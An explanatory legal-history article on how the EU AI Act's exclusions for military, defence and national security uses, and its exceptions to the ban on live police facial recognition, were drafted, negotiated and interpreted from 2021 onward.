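# National security, military and law-enforcement exclusions in the drafting of the EU AI Act

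## How the exclusion of military and national security uses was written

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices, among them social scoring and, with exceptions, live "remote biometric identification" by the police in public places, which means comparing the faces or other bodily data of passers-by with a database. It allows high-risk systems, a class that takes in many tools of police, migration and border authorities, provided they meet requirements on such matters as data, documentation and human oversight. A few other systems carry only duties of transparency, and most AI carries no specific duties at all. The obligations fall mainly on the provider, who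 develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and to a lesser extent on the deployer, who uses it. (Early drafts call the deployer the "user".)

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power to do so. Most of the Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU harmonise national rules for its internal market. Much of the Act's vocabulary therefore comes from product law, and its duties start when someone places a system on the market or puts it into service. The drafters based the limits on police biometrics on Article 16 TFEU, which covers the protection of personal data. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) limits both powers by making national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

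The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, must both agree to a Commission proposal before it becomes law. Governments take turns holding the Council's Presidency for six months, and the one holding it writes the compromise drafts. National officials review these drafts in a working party, followed by the member states' ambassadors in a committee called Coreper. Ministers then adopt the Council's negotiating position, the "general approach". After Parliament has adopted its own position, it negotiates a single text with the Council and the Commission in closed meetings called "trilogues".

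An exclusion puts a use of AI outside the Act altogether, whereas an exception to a ban or an exemption from a duty leaves the rest of the Act in force. The exclusion for military and security uses is in Article 2(3). It has an accompanying recital, which is one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles and guide their interpretation.

### Three added words, 2021

The Commission's version of Article 2(3) was a single sentence excluding AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The recital narrowed this to military use under the "exclusive remit" of the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy. The text did not mention national security, so an intelligence service that wanted to stay outside the Act would have had to argue directly from Article 4(2) TEU.

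Telecommunications officials negotiated the file in the Council, but interior and justice ministers also discussed the proposal, at an informal meeting in July 2021. On 30 September, telecommunications experts and their interior and justice counterparts held a workshop on how it would affect policing and justice. They covered procedures, costs, the availability of products and, in particular, the use of live biometric identification in public spaces. Two weeks later, the telecommunications ministers listed the Act's scope among the points that needed more work. Eighteen member states had sent written comments and drafting suggestions on the first 29 articles by the end of October.

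Slovenia, which held the Presidency, used this material to draft its first partial compromise. It announced the result in the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), dated 22 November, and called an explicit exclusion of national security the main change to the Act's scope. The report mistakenly gave the legal ground as Article 4(2) of the TFEU instead of the TEU. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), which followed a week later, cited the correct treaty.

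Only three words changed in the article, which now excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes". In the recital, Slovenia deleted the condition about the Common Foreign and Security Policy, so the military exclusion no longer depended on which part of the treaties governed an operation. It replaced the condition with the justification that public international law was the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. The recital justified the national security exclusion only by the treaty's division of powers. It also provided that a system developed exclusively for the military would come under the Act if someone used it for other purposes, but it did not yet include an equivalent provision for systems built for an intelligence service.

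### The word "exclusively", 2022

France took over the Presidency in January 2022, redrafted the remaining parts of the Act and presented a complete text on 17 June, keeping the Slovenian wording of Article 2(3). On the same day the Czech government, which would hold the Presidency next, circulated a paper on four unresolved issues, including the national security exclusion. According to the Council of the EU's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022), a "vast majority" of the member states strongly supported an explicit exclusion, although some wanted the concept clarified.

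The Czech Presidency offered delegations four wordings. They could keep the existing sentence or replace "developed or used" with the product-law terms "placed on the market or put into service", and in either case they could keep or delete "exclusively". The Presidency saw no harm in changing the verbs, because the Act did not cover the development of systems in any case. But "exclusively" prevented a system that also had a civilian purpose from being excluded, and if the word were deleted, a provider might claim the exclusion because security was one of a system's several purposes. The Presidency warned that both options without the word could make it unclear which systems the Act covered.

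Delegations debated the paper on 5 July 2022. According to the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), the Presidency then adopted the options with the widest support on each of the four issues. That support evidently did not settle whether Article 2(3) should include the word "exclusively". The first Czech draft, which was the second compromise text overall, went to the working party on 20 July. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) reproduces this draft in a form for written comments, with "exclusively" in square brackets, the usual sign in EU drafting that a word is still open.

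The rest of the paragraph now added "defence" to "military" and extended the exclusion to all activities outside the scope of Union law "and in any event" those concerning the military, defence or national security. The words "in any event" made it unnecessary to decide whether a particular security operation lay outside EU law. The exclusion applied "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", and under the recital this included both public and private entities. A contractor working for an intelligence service could therefore rely on it as much as the service itself. A new subparagraph dealt with systems that had not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU but whose output was used there for such activities.

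The recital now also gave a second reason for excluding national security, namely the "specific nature and operational needs" of the work and the national rules that already apply to it. It now included rules for systems that serve both security and other purposes, the forerunner of recital 24 in the final Act.

In July, the Czechs had dropped the word "used" from the main sentence and compensated with a separate paragraph, 2(3a), which exempted security bodies from the duties of users. The Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022), of 19 October, restored "used" and deleted paragraph 3a as superfluous. With this change, the exclusion could cover a security service's use of a system even if the provider had sold it for ordinary purposes.

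On 18 November 2022 the ambassadors agreed unanimously to send the final Czech draft to ministers without changes, and the ministers adopted it unanimously on 6 December. The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) dropped the brackets and the word "exclusively". Article 2(3) now excluded systems "if and insofar" as someone placed them on the market, put them into service or used them, "with or without modification", for military, defence or national security activities. The exclusion therefore depended on whether a particular supply or use served a security activity, rather than on whether the system had any non-military purpose, as in the Commission's text. The member states had chosen the kind of wording that their own Presidency had described as ambiguous five months earlier.

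Minutes of the ambassadors' meetings (Coreper), which the journalists' group Investigate Europe obtained, show that France made a statement in favour of the exclusion on 18 November 2022. Eight other member states later backed its position. The minutes are good evidence that France actively advocated the exclusion, but weaker evidence that France brought it about. An exclusion for national security had been in the draft since Slovenia's Presidency a year earlier, and most governments had supported the idea by June 2022. The Czech Presidency also worked from written comments and bilateral contacts with member states, which the minutes do not cover.

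### Parliament's position and the trilogues, 2023

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It proposed no exclusion for national security and kept the Commission's sentence on exclusively military systems unchanged. When negotiations with the Council began, Parliament therefore wanted to exclude only systems with an exclusively military purpose, while the Council wanted to exclude three fields and did not require the purpose to be exclusive.

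The negotiators took a long time to reach the exclusion. The first trilogue, on the evening of Parliament's vote, served mainly to set out priorities, and the second, on 18 July, dealt with less controversial parts of the Act. At the third, in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October, the Presidency, by then held by Spain, hoped to settle the Act's subject matter and scope. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) reports that the talks on this and two other topics were "inconclusive". For the fourth meeting, on 24 October, the Presidency put national security into one package with the banned practices and law enforcement. It brought no draft wording for that package, only "landing zones", or outlines of possible compromises. It planned to sound out Parliament, then draft the text, and then ask the ambassadors for a new mandate before a trilogue on 6 December.

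Until October, negotiators had discussed the exclusion in Article 2(3) as a question of scope, alongside scientific research and private use. From then on it was part of the same package as facial recognition and predictive policing, on which Parliament had its own demands and the governments had a good deal to lose.

The ambassadors granted the revised mandate in two sittings, on 29 November and 1 December. The last trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. The negotiators reached the security questions late, and Parliament's team was divided over how much to concede.

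The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) outlines what each side gave up. It is the cover note that the Presidency, by then held by Belgium, sent to the ambassadors in January to win the governments' approval, so it dwells on what the Council had kept. According to the note, the Council preserved all the special rules for police in its revised mandate, including an urgent procedure for using a high-risk system before anyone has assessed its conformity with the Act. Parliament obtained additional bans, most of them in limited form, and a requirement that police seek authorisation for biometric searches of recorded material.

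The Presidency acknowledged two concessions. Data protection authorities, or bodies that meet comparable conditions, would supervise high-risk systems in law enforcement. The Commission would also regain the power, deleted in the general approach, to control national decisions to let a system skip the conformity assessment. The new police rules also widened the use of Article 16 TFEU as a legal basis for the Act. In the general approach, Article 16 supported only the rules on live biometric identification in public places. In the January text, it supports the police rules on remote biometric identification in general, on assessing the risk that a person will offend, and on sorting people into categories by their biometric data.

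### When the final wording was settled

The Council's trilogue text of December 2023 excluded systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, but for national security it only reserved the competence of the member states. An exclusion takes a system out of the Act once its purpose qualifies, whereas a reservation leaves national powers intact but requires whoever relies on it to show that a given use of AI is an exercise of those powers.

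In the text that went to the ambassadors on 26 January 2024, the first subparagraph of Article 2(3) excludes areas outside EU law from the Act and protects the member states' competences in national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the task. The second excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or ...". The third excludes systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes.

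The wording on national security therefore reached its final form in the seven weeks between the end of the last trilogue and 26 January. The Council of the EU's note describes the January meetings as technical work to bring the recitals into line with articles already agreed, and the Presidency wrote there that it had "fine tuned" Article 2(3) to match two other recent laws, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Data Act. The lawyers may simply have written out in full a political agreement reached in December. But the exclusion may also have been extended at the technical stage, since a system used exclusively for national security has a stronger claim to it under the January text than under the December one. The Presidency did not explain the difference.

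Little in the text could change after January. The ambassadors approved it in February 2024 on the understanding that the Council would accept Parliament's vote if Parliament adopted the same text, subject only to revision by the two institutions' lawyer-linguists. The lawyer-linguists changed the style of Article 2(3), for instance from "if and insofar" to "where and in so far as", but not its substance.

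| Version | Uses outside the Act | "Exclusively"? | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Military | Yes | Recital ties the exclusion to the Common Foreign and Security Policy |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Military, national security | Yes | Recital drops that condition and cites Article 4(2) TEU |
| First Czech draft, July 2022 | Military, defence, national security, other activities outside EU law | In brackets | Any type of entity; output from systems outside the EU market |
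| General approach, December 2022 | As in July 2022 | No | Covers use "with or without modification" |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Military | Yes | None |
| Council's trilogue text, December 2023 | Military, defence | Yes | Reserves national competence over national security |
| Text of January 2024 and final Act | Military, defence, national security | Yes | Keeps the reservation of competence; areas outside EU law also stay outside the Act |

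Parliament and the Council each made one concession from their positions of 2022 and 2023: Parliament accepted that national security should be outside the Act, and the Council accepted the return of "exclusively". The Council conceded less, because it kept almost everything else it had added, including defence, the reference to any type of entity, the coverage of use as well as supply, and the clause on output.

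It kept the recital too. In January the Presidency assured the ambassadors that recital 12a, which became recital 24, had the same text as in the Council's mandate. When the member states settled that mandate, Article 2(3) did not contain the word "exclusively". The article in the final Act therefore requires an exclusive purpose, but the Council wrote the recital explaining it for a version without that requirement. Readers need both to work out how the Act treats a system with two purposes.

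## The case for and against the exclusion, and where its boundary falls

Governments defend the exclusion with the reasons given in the Council's drafts and kept in *Recital 24* of the AI Act. They argue that the treaty divides powers between the EU and its member states, that international law is better suited to military AI, and that the security services have their own operational needs and national rules.

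The recital does not specify these operational needs, but secrecy is presumably the main one. Providers of high-risk systems have to document how the systems work and show the documentation to the authorities on request, and public bodies that use such systems generally have to register them. An intelligence service that followed these rules for a surveillance tool would reveal to outsiders what it can do.

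National rules can also be demanding. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, give the example of the Dutch intelligence service AIVD, which has its own 2017 act. The AIVD may use data and algorithmic tools only to protect national security and the democratic legal order, and it must ensure that its data are accurate and complete and its models trustworthy. These duties resemble the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and human oversight, so applying the AI Act as well might add little in the Netherlands. Constantino and van der Linden doubt that this holds for every member state, and would have preferred common rules. The exclusion in Article 2(3) applies whether or not a state has such a law.

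### What campaigners asked for and what Parliament wanted

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group in The Hague, answered the treaty argument in 2022, when the Council's draft still had the short Slovenian wording. Its paper *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* argued that the Act would leave security policy to the member states and only set minimum conditions for products, mostly that they be accurate, robust and secure, and that they work as specified. ECNL saw no reason to accept less reliable systems where the stakes were highest.

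ECNL also doubted that anyone could tell in advance which systems serve national security exclusively, because developers do not build separate tools for investigating a drug gang and a bomb threat. Its example was Pegasus, NSO Group's spyware, which was nominally a national security product but which governments allegedly also used, and abused, in law enforcement. ECNL warned that even a practice the Act bans could return as a national security measure.

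ECNL proposed an amendment that was milder than its arguments. The amendment kept an exclusion for military operations under the Common Foreign and Security Policy. It also provided that activities already subject to EU law would remain so despite any national security exemption from the Act. In the accompanying explanation, ECNL called for a test of strict necessity and proportionality. ECNL also found "military purposes" unclear and asked whether the term would cover facial recognition by troops on a peacekeeping mission. The final Act does not define the term.

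Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, went further in *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments* (Korff, 2022), which ECNL published that October. He saw no justification for excluding military systems at all and wanted them to meet the conditions for high-risk systems. He also wanted a ban on any system used for decisions that significantly affect people's rights if nobody can explain or challenge its results. He based the ban on a judgment about airline passenger data in which, on his reading, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) had found such systems incompatible with the right to an effective remedy. However, a judgment about passenger data offers only limited support for a rule on weapons.

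Korff's point about national security is narrower and has better support in the case law. When a state's security measures impose duties on bodies that EU law already governs, such as companies, police forces or the EU's police agency Europol, those duties must respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. But this requirement does not oblige the EU to regulate whatever a company builds for an intelligence service.

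Once the trilogues had begun, campaigners focused on removing the Council's wording. In July 2023, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* urged negotiators to reject the "blanket exemption" for national security. Amnesty International's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, an open letter that dozens of groups signed in September, accepted that national security can justify restrictions on rights, but asked for a case-by-case assessment. The signatories' reasons were that national security has no commonly accepted definition and that some member states had used Pegasus to spy on journalists and opposition politicians. On 29 November, a week before the last trilogue, fifteen organisations wrote to member states' governments, warning that police and border authorities would use the exclusion as a loophole (Amnesty International, *Council risks failing human rights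 in the AI Act*, 2023).

Parliament's version of Article 2(3) met the letters' demand on national security, but it kept the military exclusion that Korff opposed and contained no necessity test of the kind ECNL wanted. Parliament later voted for the final text, and the harsher judgments from inside the institution come from individuals who spoke anonymously. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, quote a participant in the talks who called the battle over the exclusion one of the toughest and said that Parliament had lost it. A jurist in the conservative EPP group told them that Article 2(3) violated "every Constitution", fundamental rights and European law.

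### Does the exclusion contradict the Court?

A more careful version of the claim that Article 2(3) breaks European law starts from the CJEU's October 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net and Others*. French and Belgian law required telecoms and internet companies to keep data on every customer's connections and location for a year, partly for reasons of national security. Nine governments, including those of France, Poland and Sweden, argued that the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, did not apply. The directive excludes "activities of the State" in public security, defence and state security, and the governments considered the work of intelligence services their exclusive competence under Article 4(2) TEU.

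The Court disagreed, holding that the excluded activities are those of the state or its authorities, whereas the directive regulates telecoms providers. Storing customers' data is something providers do, even if a government has ordered it. The directive also lets governments restrict confidentiality to protect national security on certain conditions, which would be pointless if every such restriction fell outside the directive. Article 4(2) TEU did not change the result, because the Court held that the "mere fact" that a state has acted to protect national security cannot make EU law inapplicable.

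The ruling went only partly against the governments. According to the CJEU's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), a state that faces a serious threat to its national security may still order companies to retain everyone's data for a limited period.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks that the AI Act conflicts with this judgment. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Vogiatzoglou reads the judgment as limiting the national security exclusion to purely governmental activity, with no private company involved. Article 2(3) of the Act applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers companies too. Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's case law ranks as primary law, above an ordinary regulation, and would therefore override the Act. In 2021, a few months after the judgment, the member states wrote an exclusion nearly identical to Article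 2(3) into their draft of an ePrivacy Regulation, which was to replace the directive but never became law.

The judgment also supports a reply to Vogiatzoglou. The Court contrasted the ePrivacy Directive with the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which had excluded all data processing "concerning public security, defence, [and] State security". The Court explained that this broader wording could also cover processing by telecoms companies, "regardless of the person" who carried it out. The result therefore depended on how the legislature had drafted each exclusion, and Article 2(3) is much closer to the 1995 wording.

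The situations also differ. France and Belgium had imposed duties on companies that an EU law already governed, and France then denied that this law applied. In the AI Act, the EU's own legislature decided how far a new product law should reach, and the judgment does not require it to regulate every product it could. Constantino and van der Linden draw the more modest conclusion from the case that the treaty did not require the exclusion. That seems right. The governments were probably free to choose the exclusion, but they could not claim that Article 4(2) required it.

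The case law is likely to matter more when a court has to interpret the exclusion. The CJEU reads security derogations strictly, so a government relying on Article 2(3) might have to show that a system really served national security. No court appears to have ruled on the provision yet, and courts have had little occasion to do so. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's bans a year after they took effect in February 2025.

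### National security and public security

Any such case would depend on what counts as national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court defined it as the state's interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures. Public security is different, because the AI Act applies to law enforcement and counts protection against threats to public security as part of it.

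National security and public security are hard to tell apart. As Vogiatzoglou points out, another EU regulation describes public security in similar terms, as protection from a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The Court distinguishes them by how serious and specific the threat is. Tensions, disturbances and even serious crime are a general and permanent risk, whereas a threat to national security must be genuine and either present or foreseeable. A judge can apply this test to a surveillance order, but it is of little use to a developer who has to decide, before selling a system, whether the Act applies to it.

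The fullest official guidance on the exclusion is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, published on 4 February 2025. The guidelines are not binding and deal with the Act's bans, but the exclusion works the same way for the rest of the Act. The Commission adopts the Court's definition of national security and adds, also from case law, that road safety and the administration of justice fall outside it. Whether the exclusion applies depends on the purpose of a system or its use, not on the body that uses it. The Commission also states that the Act applies whenever anyone uses AI to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

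Terrorism is hard to classify because the Court gives it as an example of a threat to national security, but it is also a crime that the police investigate. The guidelines suggest that the Act covers a police investigation into a planned attack, while an intelligence service watching the same suspects can stay outside it. They do not explain whether the Act applies when the two work together.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, the Act applies to Europol and the EU border agency Frontex. *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, overstates the exclusion. It lists Europol, Frontex, French intelligence and German state police forces as users of software from the American company Palantir, then asserts that the Act does not apply when "these agencies invoke national security". For Europol and Frontex, this contradicts the guidelines. A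 police force is not exempt just because it invokes national security, if the actual purpose is to fight crime.

### One tool, three cases

Recital 24 contains the rules for systems that cross the exclusion's boundary. If police use a company's video-analysis software to find a given face in recorded camera footage, this is remote biometric identification, which the Act classes as high-risk.

If the company sells the software only to an intelligence service, which uses it only for national security, then the company, the service and any contractor that runs searches for the service don't have to comply with the Act at any point. According to the European Commission, a private operator may even use live facial recognition to gather intelligence for an intelligence agency without coming under the Act.

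If the company sells the software to both the service and the police, it must comply as the provider before it places the product on the market. The police take on the duties of a deployer when they start using it. The service still has no duties for its own searches, although its software now meets the Act's requirements. Vogiatzoglou expects companies with both kinds of customer to have to build two systems, one compliant and one not, but the recital does not require this. One compliant product can serve both customers, and a separate version makes sense only if the service wants something the Act's requirements rule out or if compliance costs more than a second version would.

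In the third case, the company sells only to the service, which later lends the software to the police for a burglary investigation. The software then comes under the Act, even if the loan is temporary. The recital makes the body that uses a system for the new purpose, here the police, responsible for its compliance. The Commission expects them to check compliance before the first search. The company has no duties under the recital because it sold the software only for an excluded purpose.

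The police could find this difficult, since they would need technical documentation that the company never had to write. They might even count as the provider, because under Article 25 anyone who changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. Neither the recital nor the guidelines settle whether this applies to a system that was previously outside the Act. If the service's analysts ran the search for the police, the service would presumably have to comply, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes work that others do on behalf of the police.

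The Act's timetable also matters in the second and third cases, because the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 but the requirements for high-risk systems take effect later.

Software can leave the scope of the AI Act more easily than it can enter it. If an intelligence service takes a product sold for police work and uses it for national security, with or without modification, that use falls outside the Act. A single search that served both a criminal case and an intelligence operation would probably still be covered, because Article 2(3) excludes only uses that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24 does not address that situation.

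### What other law covers

Other laws still apply to some uses that the AI Act excludes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its counterpart for the police, the Law Enforcement Directive, also exclude national security, but the Court's case law limits that exclusion. Vogiatzoglou concludes that EU data protection law applies whenever the personal data originally came from a company or a police force. This may go too far, because *La Quadrature du Net* was mainly about what companies must do with data, and the Court left surveillance that a state carries out by its own means largely to national law. A shopping centre that has to hand its camera footage to an intelligence service therefore remains bound by the GDPR, but the service is probably not bound by it when searching footage from its own cameras. Data protection law also does not require anyone to certify the software before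 it is sold.

The European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security, and it binds every EU member state. Korff expects the European Court of Human Rights to follow the CJEU and treat decisions by unexplainable systems as a violation of the right to a remedy. National constitutions offer further protection. The Dutch digital rights lawyer Anton Ekker told Maggiore and colleagues that the Act's exceptions would have little effect in practice, because a use that the Act permits may still violate constitutional rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and social issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less confident because oversight mostly begins after a violation and the people affected are often in no position to complain.

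When surveillance is secret, van Brakel's point about how the law is enforced matters more than Ekker's point about what it permits, because people cannot complain about a search they never hear of. The AI Act's requirements, by contrast, apply before a system is first used.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024, in which governments also obtained a national security clause. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights. For national security, the convention mostly refers states back to obligations they already had. Constantino and van der Linden note that a December 2023 draft limited the clause to "essential" interests. The final version omits that word. The convention also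 excludes national defence. Korff called this exclusion "reprehensible" when it was still a proposal, because the Council of Europe's existing human rights treaties do not exclude military matters.

International humanitarian law, including the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Geneva Conventions, binds armed forces whatever technology they use, including AI. But Constantino and van der Linden observe that if a tribunal enforces these treaties at all, it does so years later, when the victims no longer benefit. The treaties also contain no specific rules for targeting by algorithm, although NATO acquired a version of Palantir's Maven targeting system in 2025. According to CFG, the European Defence Agency is working on a non-binding framework for certifying military AI. Only 35 of the 85 states at an international summit on military AI in February 2026 endorsed the final document, compared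 with about 60 at the previous summit in 2024. CFG thinks the EU is unlikely to extend the AI Act to defence or national security while it is trying to simplify the law.

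## Police surveillance: the bans and their exceptions

Because police work falls under the AI Act, even in terrorism cases, governments had to negotiate with Parliament over which practices to ban and when the police could still use them. These negotiations produced Article 5. The Commission's draft contained one ban written specifically for the police, on live remote biometric identification in public places. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic study of the article, points out that the final Act bans more than the Commission proposed. The additions cover some forms of crime prediction, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, as well as facial recognition databases built by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or camera footage. Of these additions, only the ban on such databases has no exception.

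The case for live identification is that it can find someone while there is still time to act. A live system can alert officers while an abducted child is on a station platform, whereas recorded footage may show only that the child passed through the day before. It can also alert them when a known terrorist suspect is approaching a crowd. According to the recitals in the text the Council of the EU (2024) adopted, the public interest outweighs the risks in a few narrowly defined situations of this kind.

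Critics reply that a live system cannot look for one person without scanning everyone who walks past. The network European Digital Rights (EDRi) warned in 2020 that this would end anonymity in public places. EDRi's *Civil society statement*, the letter that campaigners sent to governments in November 2023, demanded a full ban. It argued that AI in policing enables mass surveillance and disproportionately targets already marginalised communities. Much of this criticism also appears in the Act's recitals, which state that live identification can create a feeling of constant surveillance, discourage people from demonstrating, and make errors that depend on age, ethnicity, sex or disability. A city that installs cameras and software to find abducted children also has most of what it needs to identify demonstrators. The two sides differed mainly over whether legal safeguards could contain these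 harms.

### Live identification, 2021 to 2024

The Commission proposed to let the police use live identification for three purposes: to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent an imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a terrorist attack; and to look for suspects in certain offences, taken from the list used for the European arrest warrant. That list has 32 entries, including fraud, corruption and helping people to enter the EU illegally.

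The Council's general approach of December 2022 added exceptions for threats to critical infrastructure and to health, and for any offence that carried a sentence of at least five years, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). In June 2023, Parliament deleted every exception and extended the ban to all users, including private companies.

| Version | Offences for which police could look for a suspect | Deadline for requesting authorisation in urgent cases |
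|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | 32, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | None; during or after use |
| General approach, December 2022 | The same 32, plus others with a maximum of at least five years | Without undue delay, during use |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | None | No use allowed |
| Council's trilogue text, December 2023 | 19, with a maximum of at least four years | 48 hours |
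| Final Act | 16, with a maximum of at least four years | 24 hours |

The news site netzpolitik.org made the Council's trilogue text public by printing it in full in *The Member States' Wish List*, with a commentary by Henning. The text's shorter list of offences was a concession. According to minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary argued for a longer list in Coreper in late November 2023.

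The final Act dropped computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods from the Council's 19 offences. The remaining 16 include terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but also the broad category of "environmental crime". The four-year threshold refers to the maximum sentence under national law, not the sentence a particular suspect is likely to receive, so the same offence can qualify in one member state and not in another.

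For the other two purposes, the final wording in places allows the police more than the Council's own trilogue text did. The Council's text allowed searches only for victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation. Article 5(1)(h), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adds missing persons of any age. The European Parliament's press release on the December deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, described the terrorist threat as "specific and present". The final Act also accepts a genuine threat that is only foreseeable, which is close to the CJEU's test for threats to national security. Critical infrastructure is no longer a separate ground, but it remains in a recital as an example of how a threat to life can arise.

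Point (h) bans only the use of live identification, and only for law enforcement. A company may still develop and sell such a system, subject to the rules for high-risk products. A shop that scans its customers' faces has to comply with the GDPR instead, and national data protection authorities have prohibited some such uses.

### The procedure

The Act's ban on live identification by the police took effect in February 2025. The Act gives no police force a power to use live identification, and under Article 5(5) the exceptions to the ban are available only in a member state that has passed its own law allowing them. Police in other states cannot rely on the general rules of the Law Enforcement Directive because, according to the recitals, Article 5 replaces those rules for live identification. For this use, Maggiore and colleagues were therefore wrong to write in January 2025 that governments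 would "in a matter of days" have the power to track citizens in public spaces.

Before police can use live identification to look for a suspected kidnapper at a city's railway stations, national law must allow it for kidnapping. A state may permit all three purposes or only some of them, and may cover fewer than the 16 offences. It may also pass stricter rules than the Act's or leave the ban complete. It must notify the Commission of its rules within 30 days of adopting them.

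The force then has to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. In an emergency, it can start using the system before registering it, but only after completing the assessment. The Council had wanted to let forces complete both steps afterwards.

Next, the force needs authorisation for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. (The Council's trilogue text required a judge.) The force must present objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate. The authority weighs the harm that could occur without the system against the consequences for everyone whose face it scans, and must limit the search to the period, area and people strictly necessary. Article 5 sets no maximum number of hours or cameras, so the limits depend largely on how strict the authority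 is.

If the police cannot obtain authorisation in time, they may start at once and apply within 24 hours. The recitals limit this to cases where it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to apply beforehand. If the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

During the search, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. The database must suit the case, so it would be hard to justify loading every wanted person in the country to find one kidnapper. The police also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects for someone based solely on the system's match.

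The force must notify the national data protection authority of each use, as well as the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act as a product law. Both authorities report to the Commission every year, including on the number of requests that judges or other authorities decided and the results, and the Commission publishes aggregated figures. Neither the notifications nor the published reports contain sensitive operational data, so an innocent passer-by may never learn of a particular search. The Council's trilogue text would also have let the Commission open inquiries on its own initiative or after complaints. Article 5 no longer mentions this, though the Commission can still take a member state to court under the treaties.

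### Which places count as public

The ban covers physical places that an indefinite number of people can enter, such as shops, stadiums, parks and railway stations, regardless of who owns them or whether entry requires a ticket. Recital 19 adds that publicly accessible spaces "should not include prisons or border control". The ban therefore does not cover live identification there, although the systems remain high-risk.

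In Coreper in November 2023, Greece's ambassador "demanded an explicit exclusion" for prisons and border zones, according to Maggiore and colleagues. CDT and heise online's *AI Regulation* both reported this exclusion as part of the Council's general approach a year earlier, so Greece was defending existing wording.

The exclusion is also narrower than "border zones" suggests. Under Recital 19, an airport can contain both public and non-public parts. Passport control would be non-public, but the departure hall would remain public, as would a town square near the border. The recital does not mention reception camps for asylum seekers. They might count as non-public if the law limits entry to specific, defined people, but the recital requires each case to be decided individually.

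The Council also added a provision on identity checks, which heise online described as a further exception. If someone refuses or is unable to give their name, officers may use a database to identify them without the authorisation that Article 5 requires. This differs greatly from scanning a crowd, because the person is standing in front of the officer.

The ban also does not apply to cameras that detect events without identifying anyone. Maggiore and colleagues warn that other countries could now copy the AI video surveillance that France authorised for the 2024 Paris Olympics. But the French law expressly ruled out facial recognition, so even Parliament's complete ban on live biometric identification would not have stopped this surveillance.

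### Recordings, predictions, emotions and beliefs

Parliament and the Council reached a separate compromise on recorded footage. Parliament wanted to ban biometric searches of recordings from public places unless a court authorised them in connection with a specific serious crime. The Council wanted to treat the software as high-risk and require only that its users notify the authorities. Article 26(10) requires police who search for a suspect or a convicted person to obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. It prohibits untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a missing person.

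Police do not need this authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. That exemption probably covers one of the most common uses, comparing a shop camera's picture of an unknown robber with a police database. The offence does not have to be serious, although Parliament's press release had said it would. In January 2024, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported that Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had helped negotiate for Parliament, strongly objected to the drafted text on biometric recognition in public spaces.

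Live searches face stricter rules than searches of recorded material, but the Act does not define the difference in minutes or hours. A search counts as live if the comparison happens "without a significant delay", so police cannot avoid the stricter rules by adding a short pause. Article 26(10) is one of the duties for high-risk systems, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed to December 2027 for biometric systems.

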